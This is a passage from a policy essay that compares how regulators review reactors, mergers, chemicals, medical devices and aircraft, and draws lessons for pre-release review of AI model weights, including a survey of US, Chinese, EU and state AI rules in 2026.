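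The refusal is little evidence of whether Aurora was dangerous, because the applicant has to prove that the reactor is safe, and in the NRC's view Oklo had left out too much for the staff to judge. Putting the burden of proof on the applicant is right for a product whose failures are hard to reverse. But the NRC could have applied this rule sooner by turning the application away at the start and telling Oklo exactly what was missing. An AI developer whose model may be out of date within a year would lose much more from a late refusal for missing information.

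### Did licensing stop new reactors?

Executive Order 14300 accuses the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development". It says that the United States authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, and that only two reactors authorized since then have entered commercial operation.

The record of Part 52 points to other causes as well. The NRC approved eight of the 20 applications it received, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026), but only the two new reactors at Vogtle ever ran. Companies suspended or abandoned the other approved projects because of cost or other factors. Even Vogtle finished seven years late and $18 billion over budget, and the owners of two reactors in South Carolina gave up halfway through construction in 2017. Newsio's *Trump’s nuclear power push weakens regulator and poses safety risks* (2025)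 says mismanagement of both projects bankrupted their supplier, Westinghouse. Utilities also began cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became more expensive.

But a count of approved applications leaves out the designs that companies never submitted. Few start-ups can raise the $500 million that NuScale spent, and the older rules discouraged designs other than light-water reactors. Regulation also adds to construction costs when requirements change late. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, points out that the NRC reviewed Kemmerer much faster without major changes to its regulations. If he is right, some of the earlier delay was avoidable. Licensing probably did suppress new designs, but it can't explain why companies didn't build the reactors that the NRC had approved,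 or couldn't build them affordably.

### Does faster licensing weaken the regulator?

The NRC has five commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. For decades they set safety standards without direct supervision from the White House. In June 2025 President Trump fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, after Hanson spoke publicly about the importance of independence. According to ProPublica, no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. An administration official told attendees at a meeting in Idaho to assume that the agency would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

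*DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear* (Camacho and Behr, 2025) reports that DOGE told the NRC to "rubber stamp" new reactors that the energy or defence departments had already tested. David Wright, then the NRC's chair, assured senators that the agency would stay independent. Three former chairs warned that weakening its independence would damage confidence in nuclear power (ExchangeMonitor, *Independence needed for NRC, former chairs say*, 2025). The White House now reviews all the agency's draft rules (Camacho, *How the NRC lost its independence*, 2026).

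Ho Nieh, who became chair in early 2026, argues that growing demand for electricity requires quicker decisions and that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya (2026), *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). In October the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants use evidence from government demonstration reactors, though it says it will still evaluate commercial projects independently (gHale (2026), *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*). Reusing good test data is sensible, but the executive order goes further. It directs the NRC not to revisit risks that the other departments have already addressed, even though one of them also promotes nuclear power.

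Staffing is a more immediate concern. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). That is a net loss of roughly 15% of its staff. Meanwhile, the NRC is rewriting most of its rules. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), senior Democrats Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray counted 27 rulemakings and asked whether anyone had studied their combined effect on safety.

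None of the advanced reactors that the NRC approved for construction in 2026 has operated, so there is no safety record for judging the faster reviews. The Kemmerer review, which began a year before the executive order, suggests that a regulator can save time through better organization. Firing a commissioner is harder to defend, because it gives the remaining members reason to fear losing their jobs if they refuse a licence. The head of an AI regulator would face the same pressure if the president could dismiss them over a decision on a single model.

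### What a reviewer of weights could borrow

Staged approval would suit AI models well. A developer might need one approval to offer a powerful model from its own servers and another to publish the weights. The hosted stage would show how people use the model while the developer could still withdraw it. It wouldn't show what people could do after fine-tuning a copy, so the second review would need its own tests. As under Part 52, the developer and the reviewer could agree on the required results in advance, ideally before training. Douglas's worry about momentum would be less serious than for reactors, because a developer that can't publish its weights can still earn money from the hosted model. Shoreham's owner had no other use for the plant.

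The other useful idea is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British nuclear operators must maintain one for each site, and Britain extended the practice to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The American safety analysis report serves a similar purpose, though the NRC prescribes more of its contents.

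For model weights, the main claim might be that publishing them wouldn't give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The developer could support it by showing that the model lacks the necessary knowledge and that cheap fine-tuning can't supply it. A reviewer could challenge each step and refuse the release if one was missing, as the NRC did with Oklo's application.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the engineers who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unexamined. Reviewers of model weights would need enough time and skill to look for what a safety case leaves out.

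Reviewers of AI models would also have far less data. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is a rate below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. It would take about 30,000 reactor-years of accident-free operation to show with 95% confidence that a type of reactor meets it, so engineers instead estimate the rate by combining the measured failure rates of parts such as pumps, valves and generators. An AI model has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates. Its safeguards may also fail together, because someone who fine-tunes a copy to remove one can often remove the rest at the same time.

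To prepare reactors for deliberate attacks, the NRC describes the attackers that a plant has to withstand, including their weapons and possible help from insiders, rather than relying on estimates of how likely an attack is. It tests the guards with mock assaults. A reviewer of model weights could likewise specify an attacker's skill and computing budget, and reject any model that would give such a person dangerous help.

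## What happens when review is delegated or clears by default?

Reviews like the FDA's and the NRC's take thousands of hours, and Congress has often settled for reviews that take less work. Companies can complete a large merger unless the government objects in time, and until 2016 they could sell new chemicals under a similar rule. Thousands of medical devices a year reach the market because they resemble older ones, and aircraft makers' own employees do much of the checking of new planes.

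### Mergers that wait 30 days

Before 1976, American companies often completed a merger before the government had time to study it. Even if an agency later proved the merger illegal in court, judges were often unwilling to break up the combined company, so the harm to customers continued. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act now requires the parties to most large deals to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ) and wait before completing the deal.

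The wait before closing a merger is normally 30 days, the same as before a first drug trial. The agency handling the case can issue a "Second Request" for more documents and data. The parties then can't close the deal until they have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed. After that they may go ahead, unless the agency persuades a court to stop them.

The FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,944 deals in which the agencies could have issued a Second Request. They issued 41, about one for every 47 deals. Issuing so few lets a small staff concentrate on the doubtful cases, but outsiders can't easily check whether the agencies chose the right deals. Akin Gump (2026) found that the agencies made formal statements about only a fraction of the extended investigations that closed in 2025.

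The first 30 days are only as useful as the information in the filing. The agencies introduced a more demanding form in February 2025, but a federal court struck it down a year later. While they appeal, they are accepting the old form again, though they consider it inadequate for modern mergers. When the agencies need more than 30 days, the buyer sometimes withdraws and resubmits its filing, which restarts the wait and may help it avoid a Second Request.

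A reviewer of model weights could copy the Second Request. It could look briefly at every model above the capability threshold, then pause the deadline for the few that raised doubts until their developers had answered its questions, so a developer would gain nothing by answering slowly. But the merger agencies can let a deal close when time runs out because they can still sue afterwards, although separating two companies is hard. A reviewer of model weights couldn't rely on suing later, because a lawsuit can't recover weights that people have already downloaded.

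### New chemicals before and after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. If the EPA didn't find an unreasonable risk and act on it within that time, the company could start production.

The company had to hand over any test results it already had but didn't have to run new tests. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), only about 15% of notices included health or safety data. Some tests took more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a bad result could only hurt the company's case. The EPA could demand tests, but first it generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people would be exposed to it.

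The agency therefore estimated most chemicals' toxicity from molecules with similar structures. The accuracy of these estimates varied. One manufacturer checked the EPA's predictions for a group of polymers and found them highly accurate for trout but wrong about a quarter of the time for algae growth. About 20% of notices went on to a detailed review. After the 90 days, a company could also expand production or find new uses, usually without telling the EPA, so actual exposure could be much higher than the agency had assessed.

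When the EPA let the 90-day review period pass, nobody outside the agency could tell whether it had judged the chemical safe or lacked the evidence to object. In 2016 Congress ended this default clearance by requiring the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before production. EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016) notes that the change took effect the day President Obama signed it, when several hundred chemicals were already partway through review.

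Reviews soon fell behind. The EPA had previously made formal findings on about 20% of submissions and now had to make them for every submission, but its funding for the work stayed roughly level for six years. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency typically finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days between 2017 and 2022. In June 2022, the division responsible had two human health assessors. In May 2022, 10% of the notices that companies had submitted in 2018 were still waiting for a decision.

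The EPA doesn't count these deadlines as missed, because in almost every case the applicant had "voluntarily" suspended the clock. Applicants presumably agree because they can't start production without a finding, and a rushed one might go against them. The 90-day limit is therefore a poor guide to how long a company will wait.

In GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 16 of 19 manufacturers reported delays, and six said that the process favoured existing chemicals. They have an interest in saying so, and GAO's sample wasn't representative, but the complaint is plausible because, by 2005, the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the about 62,000 chemicals already in use when its reviews began in 1979. A delay that keeps a safer replacement off the market leaves people exposed to the old chemical.

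Industry and environmental groups disagree about who is responsible for the delays. The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, counts 416 of 453 pending chemicals as past the 90-day limit, including 307 that have waited more than a year. EDF, an environmental group, blames applicants for most of the delay. GAO's findings partly support both sides, since the EPA was short of staff but also had to redo assessments when companies sent information late.

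Congress considered changes in 2026. A House draft would have required the head of the EPA to explain each missed deadline in writing, without delegating the task, and would have barred the agency from asking applicants to suspend the clock (Hill Heat, 2026). Michal Freedhoff, who ran the chemicals office under President Biden, testified that a Senate draft would in effect bring back clearance by default when the EPA missed a deadline. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* disputes this for all but one special pathway, though the law firm's own chemist testified for an industry coalition. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that Congress postponed the amendments and extended the EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026.

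The old rule would be unacceptable for dangerous model weights, but the new one shows that changing the default isn't enough. A law that barred release until a reviewer decided would need to fund the reviewers before the bar took effect. It should also require them to publish the total time each review took, including any suspensions, so that Congress could compare it with the official deadline.

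### Hip implants and substantial equivalence

The FDA clears about 3,000 medical devices a year through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer picks a device already on the market, known as a predicate, and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent". The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technology or differences that raise no new kinds of safety question. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also provide data showing that the new device is as safe and effective. The manufacturer has to wait for the FDA's decision, but it usually doesn't need a clinical trial.

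The Supreme Court noted in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that an average 510(k) review took 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for full approval of a high-risk device. But a cleared device can serve as the predicate, or point of comparison, for the next one, so a product may be many steps away from anything that researchers tested thoroughly in patients.

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, used this route for the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in 2005 without a clinical trial. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the implant's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of the earliest ancestors were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned because too many failed.

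Each step had seemed modest, but together they produced a hip with a large metal ball in an unusually shallow cup. If the surgeon placed the cup at a slightly wrong angle, the ball could grind against the cup's rim and shed cobalt and chromium into the surrounding tissue. By 2010, British records showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. DePuy recalled the implant that year, after about 93,000 people had received it. In 2016 the FDA began requiring full approval for metal-on-metal total hips.

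Chains of AI models could drift in the same way. Suppose a reviewer cleared any derivative that scored no more than 5% higher on a test of dangerous ability than the model it came from. After 15 generations, a model could score twice as high as the original without any developer breaking the rule. The reviewer should therefore compare each derivative with a fixed limit, or with the last model that went through full testing.

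Similarity to an already approved product is also weaker evidence of safety for models than for hip implants. A developer can remove a model's refusals by changing a tiny part of its weights, so two nearly identical files may behave very differently when someone asks for help with a weapon. A reviewer could reasonably clear minor derivatives quickly only if the original's tests had already covered what cheap fine-tuning could do to it. Larger changes, such as extensive training on biology, would still need new tests.

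A reviewer would also need a rule for predicates that turn out to be unsafe. Under device law, a manufacturer can base a new device on one that another company has voluntarily recalled, unless the FDA has ordered the older device off the market or a court has ruled against it. If testers found a published model dangerous, the reviewer could at least stop accepting it as a basis for comparison.

### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

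Boeing's 737 MAX was a derivative too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it as an amendment to a 1967 design and concentrated on what had changed. The FAA also lets approved employees of a manufacturer make many of the safety findings on its behalf. Fewer than 50 FAA staff supervised about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, but by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91.

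The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down by moving part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS needed signals from two kinds of sensor and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let it activate on the signal of a single sensor, which measured the angle of the airflow.

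Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers did not, and neither did the officials who decided what pilots had to learn. Those officials agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2020, a House committee reported that Boeing had also kept an important test result from the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and had called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this result and didn't report it.

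Boeing paid those employees and controlled their careers, which put them in a difficult position. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them only after the second crash, and they stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

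In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him. Either way, the FAA had come to depend on Boeing to identify which parts of the plane deserved attention.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including changes they make during certification. The FAA must approve each new manufacturer employee who will act on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with these employees can face penalties. The agency must also examine the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain findings about critical features. The law helped but didn't remove the conflict of interest.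 In 2024, an expert panel set up under the act reported that Boeing had reorganized the unit of employees who act for the FAA in a way that made retaliation against them harder but still possible.

Some delegation is probably unavoidable in AI, because developers know their models best and test them throughout training. The MAX case suggests two safeguards. Employees who test on the reviewer's behalf should be able to report directly to it, without going through a manager who wants the model released. The reviewer should also check that the published model is the one it assessed. It could do this easily by recording a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. If the developer trained the model further after the tests, the code would no longer match, and the developer would have to explain the change. Boeing's revision of MCAS was easier to miss because no check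 this simple would have exposed it.

### When the review clock runs out

These designs put pressure on different people when the reviewer falls behind.

| Design | If the reviewer is slow | If it is short of staff | How it depends on the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger notification | The parties may close the deal | It investigates fewer deals | The parties supply the documents |
| Chemical review before 2016 | The company may start production | Most notices get only a quick screening | The company needn't run tests |
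| Chemical review since 2016 | The chemical stays off the market | The queue grows | Late information restarts some of the work |
| Device equivalence | The device stays off the market | It relies on comparison with older devices | The manufacturer chooses the predicate |
| Delegated certification | The aircraft waits | It delegates more of the checking | The manufacturer's staff make the findings |

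If a product clears by default when its review is late, the public bears the risk and the applicant has little reason to complain. The applicant does complain if a late review blocks the product, which gives the agency a reason to ask for more staff or to hurry. Delegation relieves the pressure on both the applicant and the agency, which makes it attractive but makes its failures hard to notice until something goes wrong.

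The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of which default suits open weights. Suppose a review reaches its deadline unfinished, and the delay has already reduced the benefit by 2 units and will reduce it by 2 more for each further period of that length. An unreviewed release is worth 10 units on average, while a finished review is worth 20.64 before subtracting the loss from delay. Waiting is therefore better than clearing the model by default until the review has taken about six times its limit, or about a year and a half if the limit is 90 days.

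If only 0.5% of the models were dangerous, an unreviewed release would be worth 25 units and a finished review 25.41, so clearing the model would become the better choice after a delay of less than three weeks. This supports different defaults for different models. Weights above a threshold of dangerous capability should stay unpublished until the reviewer decides, while developers could release less capable ones once the review deadline passes.

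If a model stays blocked until the reviewer approves it, developers still need some relief when a review is badly late. Otherwise, the reviewer could refuse a model indefinitely without giving a reason. Once the deadline has passed, the developer could be allowed to offer the model from its own servers, provided it has met any safety conditions for hosted models.

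## What pre-release review of AI models exists in 2026?

As of December 2026, no American law requires developers to get permission before releasing an AI model. The federal government tests some of the most capable models under a voluntary framework that reportedly exempts American open-weight models. China and the European Union have stronger powers, but those powers work best against companies that run the model themselves.

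### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. Most of the order concerns defending computer networks, and only one section covers reviewing models.

That section gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these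 partners together.

The government does not approve or reject the model when the 30 days end. The section states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or distributing AI models. The FDA also has 30 days to review the plan for a drug's first trial, but it can stop the trial. Under the order, developers do not have to show officials the model, and officials who find something alarming can only ask the developer to delay its release.

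The 30 days make more sense as a head start for defenders. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to find and patch software flaws, and directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Defenders would need this head start most before an open-weight release, because attackers could run the published model without monitoring. But the order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, and a developer that publishes weights may skip that stage.

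The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

An earlier draft of the executive order asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, with getting the period cut to 30 days and keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

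Several companies had already agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, access to their models before release. The administration announced these voluntary agreements on 5 May, according to the consultancy EY. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements of this kind with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require anyone to publish the test results. It also warns that the order could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find problems.

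### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government can stop a release without using Executive Order 14409. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The order has no procedure for imposing or lifting such a ban. The ban on Fable was over by early August, and Anthropic has since released a newer version, Fable 5.2.

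On 26 June OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day but had limited the launch at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had agreed to a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events turned a voluntary framework into a licensing system. OpenAI agreed to wait, but the government had just taken a rival's best models offline. The center, a liberal think tank and fierce critic of Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that Congress never authorized such a system and that a president could use it to reward friends and punish enemies.

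Ramkumar reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) that industry executives also think skipping the voluntary review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem. The two cases show that the government can delay a release by asking, at least when the company has a hosted business to lose, but they don't prove that every leading developer now needs permission.

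Under an approval regime, OpenAI would have known what requirements GPT-5.6 had to meet, who would decide and by when. OpenAI waited 12 days for a broad launch, which is very quick by the FDA's standards, but the order would not have prevented the government from asking it to wait 12 weeks.

### A framework nobody has published

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials went through it with executives from leading AI companies. The same day, five Democratic senators demanded answers about the government's standards for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration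 On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

By September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups also wanted the framework published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, and notes that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions about it that outsiders could not answer, including whether it stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests leading models.

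Most public information about the framework comes from anonymous sources. Ramkumar's sources said that it covers closed American models with "state-of-the-art" abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, and that the White House and developers might interpret this phrase differently. The sources expected it to cover the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not those from Meta or SpaceX.

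If "state of the art" means close to the best model available, the threshold rises whenever someone builds a better one. A model could then go unreviewed even though it was more dangerous than one the government had reviewed a year earlier. The test is tolerable for hosted models, whose developers can still respond to misuse, but poor for open-weight models, which usually trail the best models by some months and may still be capable enough to do serious damage.

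### Why exempt open weights?

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open-weight models. Ramkumar also reports this, but says the exemption is for models made by American companies. That limit makes little difference to Chinese developers, because the framework is voluntary and focuses on American products. CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models, but only after they were publicly available to download.

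The exemption has a reasonable defence. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models are less capable than the best closed ones. By the time an open model reaches a dangerous level, the government has probably already tested a closed model with similar abilities and warned the people who need to prepare. The administration also worries that heavy regulation would let China take the lead in AI. American companies such as Nvidia publish open models partly to offer an alternative to cheap Chinese ones, and a month's delay could push users to competitors.

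A capability threshold would already leave out open models that are too weak to be dangerous, so the exemption for open models only affects those that would otherwise qualify for review. Those are the models the government should most want to see. Experience with a similar closed model helps defenders, but they can't learn from it how the open model behaves after someone has fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards.

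In the earlier worked example, review added 8.64 units of value per open-weight model and subtracted 2.56 units per hosted model. On those numbers, the framework applies review to the wrong group. The exemption would be right if fewer than about 0.7% of open-weight releases were dangerous. That may well be true of all uploaded models, but it is much less likely for the few that would pass the NSA's benchmark.

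The exemption could also reward developers for giving up control of their models, because a developer with a covered model might avoid review by publishing the weights. Few companies would do this today, since a valuable model is worth more to them than avoiding 30 days of voluntary testing. The incentive would be stronger if Congress made review mandatory and kept the exemption. The government would also need a rule for a company that hosts a model first and publishes its weights six months later. The review of the hosted version may not have covered fine-tuning, and the later release would be exempt.

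The White House has since asked developers for more, but compliance is still voluntary. On 29 September it announced another executive order and an accord with industry, while the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls. Several of these companies publish weights, so the auditors could review open releases if their contracts allow it. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the published commitments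 don't require companies to delay a release until they do.

### China and the European Union

China has required companies to register many public AI services since August 2023. Its Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, the service can't launch until the authorities accept the filing, so this is close to an approval regime.

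Much of the testing concerns what the model may say. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, requires a company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The first category of unacceptable content is anything that violates "core socialist values". These tests show little about whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, particularly after fine-tuning.

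The measures exempt organizations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public as a service. Posting weights for download therefore does not seem to require registration by itself, although a company that builds a public chatbot on them has to register the chatbot. Most of the Chinese companies that publish leading open models also run such chatbots, so the authorities have probably tested some version of these models. The government could also tell a company not to publish, whatever the measures require.

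Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

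In the EU, a developer doesn't need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model. Companies that signed the voluntary code of practice promise to give the Commission a report on a model's risks by about the time they release it, but they needn't wait for an answer. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

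The EU exempts open-weight models from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. This is almost the reverse of the American framework, and it is the better rule because high-stakes models get no exemption. The EU's weakness is that the Commission might learn about a danger only after release, when it could make the developer take down its own copy but could not retrieve copies that others had downloaded. If it learned earlier, it could restrict the model before release.

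### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. The state attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation but has no power under the law to delay a release.

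SB 53 covers open weights because it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. But the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b probably took less than a tenth of that, even though the model nearly matched the company's best closed model on some biorisk questions. A compute threshold is easy to check, but it can miss a small model that gained much of its ability from a larger one.

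New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can reveal that a company ignores its own safety framework, but it may come months after the company publishes a model's weights.

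| Place | Can anyone stop a release? | Does it cover open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | Not under the framework, though the government has used export controls against hosted models | Reportedly not, if an American company made them |
| China | Yes, for services offered to the public | Only when someone offers a service based on them, it seems |
| European Union | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but release doesn't require its approval | Yes, with full duties for models that pose systemic risk |
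| California | No | Yes, above a threshold of computing power |
| New York, from 2027 | No | Yes, above a threshold of computing power |
| Illinois, from 2027 | No | Probably, since the law resembles California's |

Disclosure laws still help because they make it easier to catch developers breaking their published safety promises, and they show regulators what normal testing looks like. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. Such laws also fit the gradual approach that Carpenter and Ezell described, though a catastrophe could happen before that gradual process is finished.

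### Bills in Congress

In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms, which Reuters obtained from aides and a lobbyist. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

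The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the tests and how much power the government would have. One option was to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). That would be weaker than a premarket review if developers had to provide proof only when asked, since they could publish weights before then.

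Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who proposed a licensing regime in 2023, were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By 29 September, talks over the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which include a role for federal testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

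Stronger proposals followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What happens before release | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The developer needs approval | Introduced by Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator |
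| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block them | Discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Lori Trahan, a House Democrat |

Only the MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as introduced on 3 December, clearly requires approval for each release. Without that requirement, an understaffed regulator with only the power to block releases might let a model go ahead unexamined.

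The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, defined a catastrophic risk partly by its size. *The Frontier Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, much as California's law does. A regulator could use this definition to identify which harms to worry about, but would still have to decide how likely a harm must be before refusing a release.

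Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models even before companies used them internally, and it would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models become more capable. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If open models continue to trail closed ones by less than a year, developers could publish weights as capable as today's best hosted models before the law's main tests began.

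None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed must be reintroduced. Democrats then take control, which should help the three December proposals because most of their sponsors are Democrats. President Trump could still veto them, and he rejected mandatory licensing in his executive order.

### Should review be mandatory?

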